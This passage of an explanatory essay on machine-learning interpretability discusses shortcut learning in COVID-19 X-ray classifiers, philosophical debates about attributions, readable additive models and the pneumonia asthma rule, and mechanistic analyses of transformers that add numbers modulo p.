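φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x is the X-ray to be explained, x′ is a reference image without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method in effect fades the reference image gradually into the X-ray. It measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way, multiplies that sensitivity by the change in the pixel, and averages the results over many reference images. Fading avoids the zeros in the invented example. There, if the reference is a blank image, the slope for the marker drops steadily from 1 to 0 and averages ½, which is the Shapley value.

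The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, and arrows that authors had added to published images. In other X-rays the brightest areas were the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these areas, but the areas vary with how a hospital positions its patients.

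A saliency map can look plausible and still misrepresent the network, so the team checked theirs. In 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative, they replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed a more basic sanity check, which is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and redraw the map. The map should change if it reflects what the network learned, but maps from some popular methods barely changed.

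### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

DeGrave and colleagues also generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to differ to look as if it came from the other class. They used a CycleGAN, a system of four networks. One makes negative X-rays look positive, and another does the reverse. The other two are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the first two toward convincing changes. Training also penalizes differences between an original image and the version converted to the other class and back, which discourages changes unrelated to the class.

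The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. But they also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders.

These images show which differences between the two classes of X-ray a classifier could use, but not which it does use, because the generators learned from the X-rays and not from the classifier. The team therefore ran the classifiers on the generated images. The AUC fell from over 0.99 to below 0.15, which means the classifiers ranked most of the pairs in the wrong order. The changes evidently included most of what the classifiers responded to. But lungs, markers and borders had changed together, so this test could not separate the effect of the medical signs from that of the shortcuts.

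### Swapping the markers

To separate them, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the network's log odds, where 0 means COVID-19 is as likely as not. They also moved the shoulders in negative images to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. As a control, they made each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. The last column follows from the p-values they report.

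| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image, marker from positive image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 |
| Positive image, marker from negative image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 |
| Negative image, shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 |
| Second negative image, shoulders moved | −8.75 | −3.33 | 6 |
| Negative image, marker not highlighted by the map | −1.78 | −1.77 | about 250 |
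| Positive image, marker not highlighted by the map | 6.26 | 6.35 | about 900 |

(For positive images, a "larger effect" means a larger drop.)

The first edit raised the network's estimate from about one in a million to nearly even odds, although the patient's lungs had not changed. This is direct evidence that the network responded to the marker. In the last two rows, swapping markers that the maps had not highlighted made almost no difference, so the maps had correctly indicated which markers mattered.

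The classifier still gave the positive image a probability of about 99% without its marker, so something else in the image was enough for a positive answer. The table covers only a handful of X-rays, and Janizek warned in an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "Problems only become clear once you look at many images". The edits also don't show how much of the fall in AUC at other hospitals was due to markers. Someone could investigate that by covering the markers in every test image and measuring the AUC again.

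DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The edits make this plausible, but the estimate is based mainly on the fall in AUC, which, for the reasons above, is uncertain evidence. According to the Allen School, DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, its shortcut is present in the dataset. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Like the generated images, these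 results show which shortcuts a model could use, but not whether a particular model does.

### Are attributions only summaries?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that many supposed explanations are "summary statistics of predictions". They show how a model's outputs vary with features of the input, but not how the model computes those outputs. If so, attributions are also descriptions, but of what a model predicts rather than how often it is right.

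Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race could approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use race.

This objection is weaker against methods that change the inputs. ProPublica compared people as they were, with all their correlated traits. An investigator who changes one input and holds the others fixed will find no effect if the model ignores that input. The marker swaps do this, and LIME is designed to. These methods support claims about what the output depends on, which is interpretation in the narrow sense, but they don't show how the model computes the output.

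Rudin's criticism applies more strongly to saliency maps, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, a picture's saliency map for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Likewise, a highlighted lung could mean that the network detected signs of pneumonia or merely the brightness of one hospital's X-rays.

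Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument applies to explanations that try to replace the model, such as LIME's formula for the invented classifier, which is wrong in all four rows. It doesn't apply to a statement like "swapping this marker raised the log odds from −13.86 to −0.01", which is entirely accurate without reproducing the rest of the network. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly.

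Users also have to decide which attribution to believe. LIME can give different answers for the same prediction, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces some of this variation to the random sampling of altered inputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which different methods, such as LIME and Shapley values, often rank different features as most important. Methods can give different results because they measure different things, as the invented classifier shows. A doctor who sees only a list of "important" features can't tell what was measured, so whoever presents the list should state which change to the input each score describes.

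### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher accepts that methods such as LIME use a different calculation from the original model and sometimes give different answers. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It falsely treats molecules as if they never attracted one another, but students who learn it understand gases better than before.

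In Fleisher's view, such idealizations and LIME's simplifications help in the same three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make no important difference by setting them to zero, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. For example, someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan needs to hear about small changes she could make, not about every weight in the network.

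This is a good answer to the claim that a simplified explanation can't be a real one, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution is a good idealization. Physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas someone reading a saliency map seldom knows how far to trust its scores. In the X-ray case, "The network relied on the marker" is a fair simplification for the negative image, whose score rose almost to even odds. It would be a distortion for the positive image, because it leaves out whatever kept the probability at 99%. Only the experiment could show this difference. Fleisher agrees that explanations need the same kinds of support as scientific models, such as successful predictions, and concedes that many current explanations may lack it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealization but looks for a way to distinguish it from deceptive explanation.

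### The link to the disease

In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks when a model helps people understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than ignorance of how the model works.

Sullivan compares two equally opaque networks. One classifies moles as healthy or cancerous. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so the network can help explain why a doctor should examine a particular mole. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and photographic conventions, and Sullivan finds the evidence for a link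 to hormones far too weak, a gap that knowing every weight in the network would not fill.

The X-ray networks fit this account in one respect. A full description of how they detect markers would teach us nothing about COVID-19, because the markers have no connection with the disease. But the networks also show that background knowledge is not enough to establish the link. Radiologists knew that COVID-19 can cloud the lungs, just as dermatologists know what melanoma looks like, and the networks still used markers. Researchers had to find out what the networks responded to before they could judge whether medical knowledge applied to them.

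Sullivan holds that people need a general idea of what a model picks out, though not the details, and that saliency maps can help them rule a model unsuitable. For the X-ray networks, then, some interpretation of the model was part of the evidence about the link between model and phenomenon. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's account and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in data without deriving them from an underlying theory. The X-ray networks also captured a regularity, but it lay in how people had assembled the images.

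## A readable model: pneumonia risk and the asthma rule

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read directly instead of explaining a black box after the fact. The best-known case for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes.

The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit people at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. In 1987 pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on one of the project's datasets, using 9,847 patients for training and another 4,352 for testing. The records came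 from 78 hospitals and described each patient by 46 features, such as age, temperature and blood tests. About 11% of the patients died.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, their AUC was only about 0.02 higher. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

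Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than others, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their risk below that of other patients. Treating them at home on a model's recommendation would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

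### Adding up one patient's risk

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up. Their version also lets some pairs of features contribute jointly:

log odds of death = β₀ + (sum of the fⱼ(xⱼ)) + (sum of the fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which people can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with straight lines and no pairs. The software fits the single-feature curves first and then searches the residuals for pairs worth adding. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

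Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive score means a higher risk than usual. One example is an 86-year-old woman with asthma and a temperature above 41.5 °C, whose other terms are all assumed to be zero. The published curves give approximate scores for her age and fever. Her asthma score comes from *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), in which Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to the same hospitals' data and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%.

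| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.22 |
| Total | −1.07 |

Her probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.07), or about 26%. Without asthma it would be 30%.

Doctors would probably admit her either way. The asthma term matters more for someone they might send home, such as a 45-year-old whose other scores are average. The age score for this patient is −0.27, so the model's predicted risk is 7.8% without asthma and 6.4% with it.

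A partial dependence profile averages a model's predictions, and LIME's formula approximates them. The additive model's curves are the calculation itself, so nothing is lost in reading them. They also cost no accuracy here, as the AUCs show:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
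| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the neural network on these patients. If it scored 0.02 higher than logistic regression, its score would be about 0.86, the same as the best additive model's.

The second task used 195,901 training patients and produced a model with 4,456 terms. That is too many for anyone to study, so Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that add most to a given patient's predicted risk. This list helps a doctor treating that patient, but it would leave out a rule like the one about asthma, because the asthma term lowers the predicted risk and would rank near the bottom.

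### Why the test rewarded the rule

The test patients had been in the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors had treated them in the same way. To see the effect on a test score, suppose that 8% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care and that 25% would die at home (both figures are invented). If a share p of a group dies and a model predicts q for everyone in it, the average squared error is

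p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the same for every model. The second depends on the prediction:

| Prediction for asthma patients | Error added, intensive care | Error added, home |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 0.029 |
| 25% | 0.029 | 0 |

The researchers' test data covered only patients treated in hospital. On those data, a model that had learned the asthma rule would score higher than one that had not, so a doctor who corrected the rule would lower the model's score.

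A breakdown of performance by asthma status would have been falsely reassuring. It would have shown a predicted death rate of 8% and an observed death rate of 8%. The average residual is m(x) − f(x), and asthma lowers the true mean m and the prediction f by the same amount, so the residual stays at zero. Either quantity alone would have raised the alarm. A doctor could have noticed the low death rate in a table of outcomes without any model, or the low predictions in a table of outputs without any labels. (The additive model's curve is better evidence than either table, because it allows for other differences between the groups, such as age.)

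A breakdown could expose the problem only if it included asthma patients whom doctors had treated at home, or at least outside intensive care. Everyone in the dataset was a hospital patient, and sending people with asthma home at random to collect data would be unethical. Records of patients whom doctors had chosen to send home would help only partly, because those patients probably had milder illness. *When impact trials are not feasible* describes a similar problem with comparing past patients who received a treatment with those who did not. Even if every decision matched what a model would have recommended, the two groups probably differ in other ways that affect their risk of death.

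*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature for the treatment and predicts that a retrained model would then show asthma raising the risk. This could work only if enough asthma patients had not received the treatment for the model to separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

The model's AUC might fall once doctors began to use it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues analyse a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only the group with the higher predicted risk. If withdrawing treatment harms the lower-risk group, the AUC can fall. In the asthma case, the AUC would give this warning only after patients with asthma had died at home.

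In other cases there is no warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although such tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model's AUC stays high.

### A fact about the model and a suspicion about the world

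A person who reads the asthma term learns that the model f assigns a lower risk to a patient with asthma than to an otherwise identical patient without it. She may then suspect that something protected these patients, but she can't learn from the term what it was. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, and a reader with no medical knowledge might have guessed that asthma drugs protect the lungs. The explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma.

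Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but call for further investigation. The predicted risk also jumps slightly at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's health insurance. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data has no values in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

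Lengerich and colleagues could check some suspicions of this kind against later intensive-care records that include treatments. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of failing kidneys, yet patients with moderately high levels were more likely to die than those with very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 milligrams per decilitre, which supports the explanation that treatment lowered the risk for patients with very high levels. This is still a correlation, but it is stronger evidence than the curve alone.

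Anyone who knows about the asthma term can also edit it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. For the 86-year-old patient, deleting it gives a predicted risk of 30%, and reversing its sign gives about 35%. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, object that such edits patch a model that predicts the wrong thing. It estimates how likely patients are to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users want to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. The researchers in 1997 had stated their assumption that low-risk patients would have similar outcomes in either case.

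The objection seems right, because the new asthma score is an expert's guess and all the other curves still describe patients in hospital. But Lasko and colleagues also credit the readable model with showing where the assumption failed.

### Is good performance enough?

In a talk on the pneumonia project, Caruana (2017) imagined a medical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it would be unsafe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, disagree. They defend "computational reliabilism", the view that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of this reliability can include tests against known answers, robustness checks, a record of past successes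 and failures, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma add that using a second program to explain the first only moves the problem, because users then need a reason to trust the second. For example, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that, during development, reading the most obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation. The same mistake with the asthma effect would have made a dangerous rule look medically sound. Durán and Jongsma's argument is much weaker against an additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

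The history of medicine also supports relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory, until trials showed that it was false. If a black box is more accurate than a readable model, choosing the readable one could lead to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several authors have called this choice a possible "lethal prejudice", but argues that clinicians may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret.

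A reliabilist can say that the pneumonia models were accurate for the patients they described, and could even have helped hospitals find patients who needed more than the usual care. On this view, the mistake would have been to use the models for a decision that nobody had tested them for, and anyone who asked where the data came from could have foreseen it.

This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't remove the need for interpretation. The proper test would be a trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, which gives a model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The 1990s project had planned a clinical trial, and the asthma rule was a reason to keep the neural networks out of it. The researchers had to decide whether a trial would be safe before they could have any performance data on home treatment.

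Experts can also judge a model better when they can see its rules. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say doctors should be able to assess whether a system's outputs are reasonable. A doctor who sees only a risk of 6.4% for one patient has little reason to object, but most doctors would object to the claim that asthma makes pneumonia safer. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more sign of reliability and hold that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it. Their position is therefore closer to Caruana's than it first appears.

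The asthma case is a weaker argument for additive models in particular, because someone with the neural network could have switched the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" for each patient and watched the predictions change. With only 46 features, they could have tested every feature this way, without labels. But the effect of asthma might have varied with a patient's other features, so they would have had more to examine than the single asthma term in an additive model.

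### What readability costs

Recent comparisons suggest that on tabular data, using a readable model often sacrifices almost no accuracy. Several of them use the explainable boosting machine, a current version of the additive model with pairs. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), it had an AUC of 0.8430 on 88,413 test respondents. The opaque models it was compared with, which included neural networks and boosted trees, had AUCs of at most 0.8440. It scored all the respondents in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate of the other models took about 19 minutes.

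*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average scores over 40 datasets of 0.9188 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.9174 for LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the explainable boosting machine's lead was larger on those. The published averages imply that on the other 24 it scored about 0.908 and LightGBM about 0.909, so the fairest conclusion is that the two performed about equally well.

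*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* did find that a black box outperformed an additive model, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900. The additive model used splines, which are smooth curves. Caruana and colleagues had found that splines miss some of the detail in the pneumonia data and are only about as accurate as logistic regression, so the choice of curve may account for part of the gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen kinds of readable models on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train.

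All these results concern tables whose columns mean something to a person. An additive model with one curve per pixel would be no easier to understand than the X-ray networks.

There is less evidence that readability helps doctors. Lengerich and colleagues used additive models to find where hospitals might treat patients earlier, which helps researchers and guideline writers. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can raise, lower or not change clinicians' trust in a system. Trust is also the wrong measure for the asthma rule, since a doctor who understood the rule should have trusted the model less. A better experiment would give doctors a model with a known fault of this kind and count how many find it.

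## Recovering the algorithm: networks that add numbers in a cycle

Researchers have worked out, step by step, how a few small neural networks compute their answers, though nobody can read a network's weights the way a doctor reads the asthma term. They call this practice mechanistic interpretability. A common test case is addition in a cycle, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

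There are only p² possible questions, and a network can learn to answer all of them correctly. If we know that a network does this, we know what function it has learned, but not how it computes that function.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Its single layer has an attention mechanism that combines information about the two numbers and passes it to 512 neurons. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

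The network turned out to treat numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network then does the following:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). This places both numbers on a circle.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
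3. For each candidate c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. When p is prime, this happens only if c is the correct answer.

We can check this by hand for 3 + 5 modulo 7. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Their sum is 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The scores are the values of cos(2πk(8 − c)/7):

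| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to pick out 1, but with k = 1 alone the correct answer leads by only 0.38, so a little noise could change the result. With all three frequencies it leads by 3.5.

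The network for p = 113 relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in such networks to their random initial weights.

### Testing the account by breaking the network

Some of the evidence can be gathered without knowing the correct answers. The network produces 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A weighted sum of five cosine terms, one per frequency, accounts for 95% of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for most of each neuron's behaviour.

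Nanda and colleagues then used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. The loss in the table is close to 0 when a network gives confident correct answers, and would be ln 113 ≈ 4.73 if it gave every answer the same probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
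| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine signals that feed the scores | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten signals | 5.27 |

Every row reports performance, but four of the five are for networks that the researchers had altered, and the account of the algorithm predicted which alterations would hurt performance. The losses are therefore evidence about how the network works, much as swapping the markers on X-rays showed what a classifier responded to.

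Two of the alterations improved the loss, so the parts that the account leaves out were evidently doing slight harm. The sines and cosines therefore describe a somewhat better network than the real one. The low losses show that the named parts are enough to add the numbers, and the last row shows that the network needs them, but neither result shows that the account is complete.

The researchers originally aimed to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new questions correctly. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. To track the change, they turned two of the ablations into progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only those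 frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network starts to depend on rotation.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the rotation method was forming, so excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The ordinary training and test losses were flat, and a developer looking only at those would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and stopped learning. The test loss then dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network shed what it had memorised.

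The researchers could compute these measures only after finding the five frequencies, which they did by studying the finished network. They also couldn't use the measures to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### Clock or pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that some equally accurate networks seemed to use a different method. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals together, as the clock method requires. The other had fixed attention, which could only add the signals for the two numbers.

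The second kind appeared to find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its position is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint gives half the summed angle, but the first factor can be negative, which reverses the direction. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

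The two methods give different scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on c, so it rarely changes which candidate wins. It only makes the network less decisive when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Four sums that equal 1 modulo 7 show the effect on the correct answer's score:

| Sum | Clock, any k | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
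|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The sum 2 + 6 is the weakest at one frequency but among the strongest at the other. Because of differences like this, a pizza network can get every sum right by using several circles.

Both networks answer every question correctly, so no breakdown of accuracy can tell them apart, but a breakdown of the correct answers' scores by a − b can help. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of these scores among questions with the same a − b by the spread among all questions. The result is near 0 if a − b determines the score and near 1 if it makes no difference. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

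The difference also showed in the networks' accuracy under ablation. Reducing each number's representation to a single circle lowered the pizza network's overall accuracy to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

This breakdown probably comes closer to revealing an algorithm than any other so far. However, there are many ways to sort 3,481 questions, and the reason to sort them by a − b comes from the pizza formula. Someone with only the breakdown would know that the network was less sure of some sums but would still have to work out why.

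A good fit is not enough to identify the algorithm either. On a single circle, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula accounted for 99%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) likewise found that formulas of either type explain 81% of the variance in artificial scores of the other type. When clock formulas are fitted to pizza scores, this number follows from the extra |cos| factor in the pizza formula. Over a full circle, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the clock formula can explain (2/π)² / ½ ≈ 0.81 of the variance.

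Many networks fit neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy in their main experiments arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out one general procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

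A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use approximate clues instead. For example, when adding 3 + 5 modulo 7, the frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only the correct answer, 1, gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. The researchers could also replace neurons with simple sine curves in networks of up to four layers, over a wide range of training settings, without losing accuracy.

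They accept that the details can differ between networks, just as two programs can follow the same search procedure while storing their data differently. So their proposal doesn't contradict the clock and pizza accounts, which are more detailed descriptions.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute those accounts in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of trained networks, and also examined the published clock and pizza networks. In both kinds, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, as the pizza method predicts, and the neurons responded most strongly when a was close to b. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

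This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in nearly the same way, but it doesn't by itself explain why their final scores differ so much (0.17 for one example and 0.85 for the other). The two teams measured different things, and networks with ordinary attention may start out using something like the pizza algorithm and then remove most of the dependence on a − b.

A score near 1 on the measure doesn't prove that a network is a clock, either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports scores of 0.976 to 0.990 for networks that receive each number through separate weights. In networks of this design, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a third arrangement, shaped like the surface of a doughnut. Sorting the scores by a − b therefore narrows down the possible algorithms but doesn't identify which one a network uses.

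### Proving an accuracy instead of measuring it

The ablation tests used performance figures as evidence for an interpretation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an interpretation to prove a performance figure.

A set of 151 small transformers, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 9, 36, 20 and 35, a network would therefore put about three-quarters of its attention on 36 and nearly all the rest on 35, and 36 would get the highest score.

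Each proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some number. It consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, together with a record of running the calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that record. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

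| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. For brute force, those numbers are the entire table of outputs, with 64 scores for each input.

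The cubic proof uses the network's division into a part that directs attention, a part that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a network that gives the correct output for certain simple sequences must also do so for more complicated ones. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

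The sub-cubic proofs use the full interpretation to avoid checking even those combinations. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proofs can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

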